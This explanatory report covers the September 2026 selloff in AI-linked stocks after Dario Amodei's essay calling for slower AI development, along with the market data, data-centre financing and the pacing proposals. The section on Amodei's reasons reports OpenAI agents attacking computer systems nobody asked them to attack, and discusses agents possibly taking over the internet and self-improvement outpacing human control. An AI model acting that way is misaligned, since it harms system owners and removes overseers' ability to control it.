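# The September 2026 fall in AI stocks after AI company leaders warned of existential risk

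## What were investors buying when they bought AI stocks?

On Monday 14 September 2026, shares in companies tied to artificial intelligence fell worldwide. Two days earlier Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had called for slower development of the most capable AI systems because they might endanger humanity. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed, and so did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, lost 1.2% in early trading and touched a six-week low, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *AI risk warnings rattle global markets* (2026).

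Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded that day. Investors mostly sold stock in companies that supply them: chipmakers, cloud companies and data centre builders.

### Prices and distant profits

A share is part-ownership of a company, and gives its owner a claim on a slice of whatever the company earns from now on. Buyers discount those future earnings. A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn interest in the meantime and because the later one may never arrive. If investors expect profits per share of E₁ next year, E₂ the year after and so on, and discount them at a yearly rate r, the price is

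P = E₁/(1+r) + E₂/(1+r)² + E₃/(1+r)³ + …

This assumes, for simplicity, that the company pays out all its profits. If profits grow forever at a steady rate g, the sum reduces to P = E₁/(r − g).

Suppose a company is expected to earn $1 a share next year, with growth of 6% a year after that and a discount rate of 9%. The formula gives a price of $33.33, of which the first five years of profit account for only $4.34, or 13%. If news then led investors to expect 5% growth after year five, without changing their forecasts for the first five years, the price would drop to about $25.88 that day, a fall of 22%.

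The discount rate matters almost as much. If it rises from 9% to 9.5% while growth stays at 6%, the same share loses 14% of its value. Reuters noted on the day of the selloff that bond yields, which feed into the discount rate, were at multi-year highs. So a fall in price alone doesn't show how much was due to lower hopes for AI profits and how much to higher interest rates.

Share prices were already high by historical standards. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May, described valuation pressures as elevated. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), which covers the November edition, reports that prices were still high, although they had fallen over the year relative to forecast earnings because the forecasts had risen. It adds that the extra return shares offered over safe bonds was near the bottom of its historical range. That left investors with little protection if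 the forecasts turned out wrong.

### The indexes

An index tracks the combined price of a list of shares, usually giving bigger companies more weight. Reports of the September fall repeatedly cite three indexes. The Nasdaq 100 covers about 100 large non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly every share on that exchange, including those of small companies and banks. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index covers only chip companies. Reporters often add the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies from every industry.

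The more heavily an index is weighted toward chipmakers, the more it falls when chip stocks fall. On 23 June 2026 the memory maker Micron lost 13.2%. The Nasdaq 100 fell 3.3% and the S&P 500 only 1.4%, according to Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment*. Michigan Public's *Is AI 'one big bubble'?*, an NPR report of the same session, said "the tech-heavy Nasdaq index" lost over 2%, presumably meaning the Composite. Both figures are correct, because "the Nasdaq" can refer to either index. A headline may also give a figure from the middle of the day, as with the 1.2% fall of 14 September, and the closing figure may differ.

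### From a subscription to a memory chip

An insurance company might pay Anthropic to have Claude read its claims. Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. It rents the computers that run Claude from two kinds of company. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent), run the largest cloud data centres and have big, profitable businesses besides AI. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger companies that rent out AI computing power and usually borrow to build it. Hyperscalers sometimes rent from neoclouds when their own data centres are full.

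Both kinds of landlord fill their data centers with processors, mainly Nvidia's. Those processors need fast memory, which a handful of firms make, including Micron in the United States and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. So some of the insurer's money goes to a memory maker three steps away.

Near the end of the chain, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to 26 July, of which $89 billion came from data centres. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief, Colette Kress, said $49 billion of that came from hyperscalers and $40 billion from neoclouds, industrial firms and other businesses. (Nvidia's fiscal years run ahead of the calendar.) Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* records that Nvidia had promised its own suppliers $279 billion, mostly for memory, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier. Scarce memory had also lifted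 Micron's shares by close to 800% in the year to June.

The memory maker and Nvidia get paid before the data centre opens. The insurer pays last, month by month, if it still wants the service. An order for chips in 2026 is therefore a bet on what insurers and other customers will pay for AI in 2028 or 2030.

The bet can be lopsided, as Anthropic's finances showed when it filed for a stock-market listing in October. The company must pay for the computing it has reserved, while its customers can leave whenever they like (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Accounts of the filing differ on the total. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) has the lowest figure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, and *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026) gets $895 billion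 from an amended version, counting both purchase commitments and leases. Francis compares the $895 billion with revenue of $17 billion in the latest quarter. At that pace the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales, but about half fall due before the end of 2030, so Anthropic can only meet them by growing a great deal.

### Who paid for the data centres

Hyperscalers buy chips years before they collect the money from users, and at first they covered that gap largely out of their own profits. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve's November report credits their strong cash flow with limiting their need to borrow, at least until 2026. By then the five largest were on course for nearly $800 billion of capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) in a single year, and borrowing had risen sharply.

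According to Federal Reserve figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), debt issues tied to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the year's bond issues by creditworthy companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% in 2023. *32万亿美元市值背后* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg analysis, reports that weaker borrowers among AI data centre developers, such as TeraWulf and Applied Digital, had sold more than $43 billion of riskier, high-yield bonds by mid-October.

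Seven large companies also had commitments that accountants do not class as debt. The Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion in leases they had signed but not yet begun, and another $2 trillion or more in guarantees of equipment's future value and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. The Fed cautioned that these totals are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. A twenty-year lease spreads its cost over twenty years, and many guarantees will never cost anything. Still, a developer with poor credit can borrow against a lease that Microsoft or Amazon has signed, so the risk reaches the bond funds and life insurers that lend to the developer. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that difficulty in seeing where the risk lies "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts".

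### Circular financing

Some of the money AI suppliers received came from the suppliers themselves through circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys from it. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to CRN's *Amazon-Backed Anthropic Inks Microsoft, Nvidia Deals*. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) noted that the circularity had drawn skepticism. Amazon and Alphabet also own large stakes in Anthropic and rent computers to it. In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026), the economist Dean Baker sees nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer, but observes that a good part of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet came from them, directly or indirectly.

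Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI are the best-known case. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) discusses the first version, a September 2025 letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest as much as $100 billion and OpenAI would fill the new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips. By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was calling the figure "never a commitment", according to *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (The News International, 2026). A $250 billion guarantee was reported in July, but the contract Nvidia signed in August is capped at $105 billion.

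SB Energy, a company linked to the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing a data-centre campus in Ohio with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI will lease it for 20 years and, with limited exceptions, must use Nvidia equipment there. If OpenAI fails to pay, Nvidia covers the shortfall up to a cap of $105 billion. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* lists construction, power and transmission lines as covered by the guarantee; the chips are paid for separately.

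The deal appeals to Nvidia because of that separate bill. The company puts its revenue from each gigawatt of its newest systems at $40 billion, so filling the campus once would bring in about $170 billion. Kress gave a range of $150 billion to $200 billion, and expects the systems to be replaced several times over the life of the leases. At the gross margin of about 72% that Nvidia forecasts for next year, filling the campus once would earn it about $122 billion before overheads and tax, more than the most it could lose on the guarantee. The guarantee also takes effect in stages, starting in the fiscal year that begins in early 2028, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

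That arithmetic holds only if someone buys the chips. OpenAI or its lenders must still find the $170 billion, and if OpenAI failed after the buildings were ready but before the racks were full, Nvidia could owe rent on a site that had earned it little. Kress acknowledged on the August call that "some will call this circular financing" but argued that the risk is limited because other customers could take over the equipment. Her argument is reasonable if one lab fails, but weaker if demand for AI computing drops everywhere at once, since the other customers would then be cutting back too.

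After the July reports, credit traders raised the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default for five years from 0.40% to 0.82% of the sum insured, according to an investment manager in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. Nvidia's shareholders were also exposed through its investments in frontier labs that it supplies. It had put nearly $50 billion into the labs, and gains on its shareholdings added $7.77 billion to second-quarter profit. Its reported earnings therefore rise and fall with the labs' valuations.

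### AI's weight in the market

By the autumn of 2026, a person with an ordinary index fund owned a lot of AI stock. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, calculated on 11 October that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500. If those companies' shares fell by 10% and nothing else moved, the index would lose nearly 5%.

The 49% figure depends on which companies are on the list, as Bianco concedes. This list draws on the work of a J.P. Morgan strategist and has 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight electricity suppliers and four makers of capital equipment. It also counts the whole of a company like Amazon, including its shops and warehouses, so the share of the index's value that depends on AI must be smaller than 49%. Even so, Nvidia alone was about 8% of the index. In June, The Business Times' *US tech stocks’ market dominance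 presents new risks* (2026) put technology's share well above its level in the dotcom bubble of around 2000.

Ten companies, all linked to AI, accounted for more than half of the nearly $32 trillion in value that the S&P 500 gained between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 3 November 2026, according to a Bloomberg analysis summarised by 凤凰网. In 2026, the steepest gains came from other shares in the supply chain than Nvidia's, such as Micron's. By late August Nvidia had risen just 12% since January, about a fifth of the gain in a leading chip index, which implies that the chip sector as a whole rose roughly 60%.

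## What did the AI company leaders warn of, and what did they propose?

The warnings that reached these investors in September 2026 began on Tuesday the 8th, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

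Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied in public that "Jacob is correct here", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported.

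By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Coxon had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and pointed out that he therefore gained nothing by talking up Anthropic's value. All this is good evidence that people inside Anthropic were frightened, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Dario Amodei's essay, four days later, offered more evidence on that question.

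### The two developments that changed Amodei's mind

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on Saturday 12 September. The phrase in its title came from an open letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* explains that they wanted the tools ready but weren't yet asking anyone to use them. Amodei went further and asked companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up, which he called pacing. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he told CBS News that AI's exponential growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

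He gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors. Left unchecked, the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

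The loop worries people because it gives safety researchers less time with each model than they had with the one before. Suppose a lab takes eight months to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next. The following models would take four months, two months, one month and so on, and the whole endless series would fit into sixteen months. Real development times can't keep halving like that, because training still takes chips, electricity and time, but even a milder speedup would leave less time for safety research on each model.

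Some evidence for Amodei's first reason came in November, after Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This supports Amodei's view that AI development is speeding up and that AI is contributing to the speed-up. But the estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, and a doubled pace is still some way short of a process that nobody can follow.

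Amodei's second reason was a security incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that more capable agents with the same disposition could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. This worry assumes that capabilities keep accelerating and that the labs don't fix the misbehaviour in the meantime. The second assumption is more open to doubt. But Amodei noted that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he couldn't blame the problem on one careless company.

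He had not always favoured slowing down. He wrote that when campaigners called for a pause in 2023, the idea made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying them for alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He argued that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and researchers spent that time on alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall a great deal.

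### Three steps and one promise

The plan in the essay has three steps, each of which needs the consent of more parties than the last.

| Step | Who has to agree | Status on 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each frontier lab with employee-like access | A single company | Anthropic committed itself; Amodei urged governments to require the same of other labs |
| Labs adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Frontier companies in democratic countries, with government help | Urged |
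| Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | Rival states | Urged, "to the extent this is possible" |

The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. He put it first because labs have little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down unless outsiders can see what that rival is doing.

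The second step could conflict with competition rules, which generally forbid rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The third step would require a government to verify what laboratories in another country were doing. When Amodei restated the plan in November, he named China and paired cooperation on safety with keeping American export controls in place.

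By the weekend before shares fell, the only commitment was one company's promise to invite evaluators in, which does not require anyone to buy fewer chips. No lab announced a halt to training. Amodei had ruled that out in his essay, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman and Musk replied within hours. Both were favourable, as were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. It was unusual for the heads of competing labs to agree in public that their industry was moving too fast. But the second step would take much more than favourable replies, because the companies would have to agree on actual limits and get permission to do so.

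Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, questioned whether AI company leaders should set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Others went further and called the warnings self-serving. Karpf's main question was whether the AI industry should police itself. Amodei's plan gives governments and outside evaluators a role, but until a law exists, the evaluators at Anthropic can only hold the company to standards it chose.

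Turning the idea into law went slowly. In October someone leaked a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas like those in the pacing essay were so new that the company was "still working on if or how" to write them as policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for what the bill contains. He thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering this one as a template in September.

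### A proposed law

The pacing proposals became more definite on Monday 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Evaluators had by then begun work at Anthropic. He now outlined a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, with five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
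2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models, with the power to block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would have employee-like access, as in the September plan.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

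Parekh believes that no head of a frontier lab had proposed the fourth item before. Amodei found it hard to draw the line, because AI companies have used their models for years to write code that filters training data and to make chips do arithmetic more efficiently. At the other extreme is what he called full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that model builds the next, with no human intervening or understanding. He wrote that AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon, and he thought it would be dangerous for any company to try. With a waiting period, a regulator wouldn't have to rule on every task in between. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen that substantially.

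The wait matters more as AI development speeds up. Waiting 60 days is a modest delay for a lab that needs eight months per model, but it would nearly quadruple the time for a lab that could otherwise finish a generation in three weeks. The lab could keep doing research with its previous model while it waited, so the true delay would be somewhat shorter.

The fifth principle sets no time limit on its restrictions, and could slow developers more than the fourth. A model above a threshold would stay blocked until its developer's safety work caught up, whether that took a month or three years. The size of the delay would depend on where officials set the thresholds and what they accept as proof of safety.

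Amodei also wanted the federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), a persistent critic of Amodei, strongly endorsed both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also agreed that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

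### What Anthropic imposed on itself

Amodei also announced measures that Anthropic could take on its own. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

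Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately. Amodei called the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. He wants Congress to impose a wait four to six times as long on everyone.

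Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that catch attempts at misuse, and this delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

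Amodei described the six-week delay as "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The day before the essay appeared, rival lab Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares rose on the day the essay appeared.

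It is harder to tell whether the delay set Anthropic back by six weeks. On the forum LessWrong, where StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader called Archimedes wondered if it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that after such a public statement, an employee would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could check whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans if they have the access that Amodei promised them. The transfer of senior capabilities staff is harder to dismiss, because the people who move can no longer do their old jobs.

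### Why not stop?

Amodei argues for modest limits and rejects a halt, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". In his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also quotes Amodei's claim that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He thinks people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

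Amodei also has a theory, which he calls the Race to the Top, of how one company's caution spreads to others. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that attracts recruits and customers, which pushes its rivals to copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice swayed them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. The method works best for the company in the lead, but he admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

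The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. After the first essay, he had compared the labs to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrects the 50 to 85 and still argues that the driver should stop.

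Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and that the company makes no progress during each 14-day wait. The six waits would then add only 84 days. He regards both assumptions as generous to Amodei.

The same calculation with the proposed law's 60 to 90 days gives 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. That falls within the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk, so by this rough measure the law might provide enough time, while the voluntary version would fall far short. Häggström's main complaint is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally.

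RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, defended Amodei's condition. He argued that if things have about an 80% chance of going well when your own lab builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60% when a less careful rival does, then a lab that stops alone doubles the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%.

These numbers are only illustrative. Häggström belongs to a camp that wants labs to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", in the hope that others would follow. If a halt by everyone raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%, stopping alone would be better only if the chance of others following were above 57%. If Anthropic were no safer than its rivals, so that both figures were 60%, any chance of others following would make stopping the better choice. Amodei's refusal to stop first therefore depends heavily on his belief that Anthropic builds AI more safely than its rivals.

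Mowshowitz doubts that it is safe enough. He accepts that competition can spread good practices, but he considers Anthropic's "top" to be "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, the benefit of leading on safety doesn't justify joining the race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also get others to improve their practices, though somewhat less effectively, and Mowshowitz concludes that a company doesn't need to be in front. He also complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risks very small.

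Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, commended Amodei for writing and called the second essay a step in the right direction, but disagreed about how much time alignment will take. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic law can't provide enough time and an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then proceed as slowly as possible without losing.

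## How far did AI stocks fall, and how soon did they recover?

Amodei's essay came out on a Saturday, so investors had more than a day to think about it before any major stock exchange opened. On Monday 14 September they sold chip stocks heavily and other stocks only a little. The Nasdaq 100 lost 0.82% that day, had recovered the loss by the following Monday, and set a record on Tuesday 22 September. Chip stocks fell much more in October.

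### From Seoul to New York

Markets in Seoul and Tokyo opened first, when it was still Sunday evening in New York. The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, opened 3.1% lower and Japan's Nikkei 225 opened 0.55% lower, according to 卢 (2026), in *日股跳水，软银集团跌近12％，铠侠跌超8％*. Within an hour, the Nikkei's loss had tripled to 1.64%.

SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell the most in Asia. Its shares dropped by as much as 13.2%, according to Reuters figures in 凤凰网's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026). SoftBank's shareholders had a second reason to sell, because Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. Kioxia, which makes flash memory, lost up to 9.8%, and Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking machines, lost 3.7%.

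Some buyers had returned by early afternoon, when SoftBank was down 11.2%, the Kospi 2.5% and the Nikkei 0.8%, according to the Associated Press report *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (Chan, 2026). The main indexes in Hong Kong and Shanghai had risen slightly, even though AI stocks fell in many countries that Monday.

In Europe, ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on chips, fell 6%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large companies in the eurozone, closed 1.02% lower, back at its late-July level. The index had been weak for two weeks before the warnings, according to trend's *Europas Börsen schließen tiefer* (2026).

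At 9:41 a.m., eleven minutes after New York opened, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down 6% at 11,114.65, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026). By 10 a.m. the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 1.24% to 29,004, according to onvista's *KI-Sorgen belasten Wall Street* (2026). Reuters also reported a 1.2% fall that morning, to a six-week low.

The indexes had risen from their lows by midday, according to the Dow Jones newswire's *MÄRKTE USA/Schwächer* (2026). A slight easing in oil prices helped. The Nasdaq 100 closed at 4 p.m. at 29,127.16, according to onvista's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), and had recovered about a third of its 10 a.m. loss.

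The Nasdaq Composite closed down 147 points, or 0.6%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Comparing that figure with the Nasdaq 100's 1.2% fall that morning would overstate the recovery.

| When | Index or share | Change since Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, at the open | Kospi | −3.1% |
| Tokyo, at its lowest | SoftBank | −13.2% |
| Seoul, early afternoon | Kospi | −2.5% |
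| Tokyo, early afternoon | SoftBank | −11.2% |
| New York, 9:41 a.m. | Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −6% |
| New York, 10 a.m. | Nasdaq 100 | −1.24% |
| Europe, at the close | Euro Stoxx 50 | −1.02% |
| New York, at the close | Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% |
| New York, at the close | Nasdaq 100 | −0.82% |
| New York, at the close | Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% |
| New York, at the close | S&P 500 | −0.48% |
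| New York, at the close | Nvidia | −3.36% |
| New York, at the close | Micron | −5.3% |

### Chipmakers did not bounce back that day

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index closed 5.86% lower, almost exactly where it had been eleven minutes after the market opened. The afternoon's improvement in the Nasdaq 100 must therefore have come mostly from companies other than chipmakers. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet all rose that day.

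Several other chipmakers fell more than Nvidia. AMD lost 4.40%, Broadcom 4.77%, Intel 5.59% and Marvell 7.32%, according to *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the session. Of these companies, only Marvell fell more than the chip index, which lost 5.86%, so the other companies in the index must have fallen by more than that on average.

The chip index lost about seven times as much as the Nasdaq 100 and twelve times as much as the S&P 500. Even the S&P 500's small loss seems to have come largely from chip stocks. Nvidia makes up about 8% of the index, so a 3.36% fall in its shares would by itself take about 0.27% off the index, more than half of its 0.48% loss. Gains and losses in the other 500 or so shares nearly cancelled out.

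Eight of the S&P 500's eleven sectors fell, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Technology lost 1.67% and industrial companies lost 1.44%. Communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%, and health care gained 1.35%.

A $10,000 investment in a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 on Friday evening was worth $9,918 by Monday evening. The same sum in a fund tracking the chip index was worth $9,414. Headline words such as "plunge" describe the chip index's fall much better than the Nasdaq 100's.

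### Was it a big fall?

The Nasdaq 100's fall on 14 September was ordinary for a bad day. The index fell four times as much, 3.3%, on 23 June, after a selloff in South Korea made investors nervous about chip stocks. Micron lost about two and a half times as much that day as on 14 September. The June selloff started without a warning about human extinction. Axios attributed it to several causes, including worries about what AI was costing the companies that use it.

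Chip stocks had a very bad day on 14 September, but it was not the only one that summer. On 18 August, 每日经济新闻 had also reported the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index down 6% during trading. Korean shares had a worse day on 23 March, when they fell by more than 6%, twice the Kospi's loss at the open on 14 September, and SK Hynix fell by more than 7%, according to an earlier report in 卢's newspaper.

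The phrase "six-week low" makes the fall sound larger than it was. It means that the Nasdaq 100 was at its lowest since about the beginning of August, but not how far it had fallen. An index that has barely moved for six weeks can reach a six-week low by slipping half a percent, while an index that has just risen 20% can drop 10% and still be well above its six-week low.

The Nasdaq 100 was already close to its six-week low before the weekend, since a fall of about 1.2% from Friday's close took it below every price of the previous six weeks. Investors had pushed prices up on Friday after earlier losses, but onvista called the rebound a flash in the pan.

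At ten o'clock on 14 September the index stood at 29,004, a six-week low but less than 6% below its previous peak, so it may still have been high by the standards of the year. The previous peak must have been below 30,770, because the index set a record at that level on 22 September.

### Tuesday was worse, and then prices rose

The fall continued on Tuesday 15 September. The Nasdaq Composite lost another 0.84%, the S&P 500 0.52% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, 0.69%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026). All three lost more than they had on Monday. Some investors may have taken an extra day to act on the warnings, but by then commentators were mostly talking about the interest-rate rise they expected from the Federal Reserve on Wednesday.

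Over the two days, the Nasdaq Composite lost about 1.4% and the S&P 500 lost 1%. Küfner (2026) reported in *Schlussglocke* that chip shares and the Nasdaq rose on Friday, while the Dow fell.

The Nasdaq 100 closed at about 29,368 on Friday 11 September, the last session before Amodei's essay. Within five trading sessions of the fall, it had recovered to close at about 30,482 on Monday 21 September, 3.8% above its level before the essay. It had probably recovered by Friday 18 September, because otherwise it would have had to rise by more than 3.8% on the Monday alone, a larger move than its fall on 23 June.

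On Tuesday 22 September, the index reached a record high of 30,770 and closed at 30,732.40, according to trend's *US-Börsen uneinheitlich* (2026). It had gained 5.5% in the six sessions since the close on 14 September, so the $10,000 investment that had fallen to $9,918 was now worth $10,465.

Meta's new AI assistant, Muse, helped to lift technology shares to their new highs, according to ntv's *KI-Fantasien geben der Wall Street Auftrieb* (2026). It also led investors to sell shares in banks, insurers and online travel agents, trend reported, because an AI assistant might find better deals for customers who had not bothered to switch. Shares in the stockbroker Charles Schwab fell 6.1% and those in the insurer Allstate 5.5%. Eight days earlier, investors had instead sold shares in AI's suppliers on talk of slower AI progress.

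The record doesn't mean that every chipmaker had recovered its losses, because Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet also have large weights in the Nasdaq 100, and they rose on the day the chipmakers fell. The whole market hadn't recovered, either. The Dow lost only 0.29% on 14 September, but by the close on 22 September it had fallen more than 1% further.

| Close | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Dow Jones |
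|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 11 September | 26,333 | 7,657 | 52,573 |
| Monday 14 September | 26,186 | 7,620 | 52,421 |
| Tuesday 15 September | about 25,970 | 7,580 | about 52,060 |
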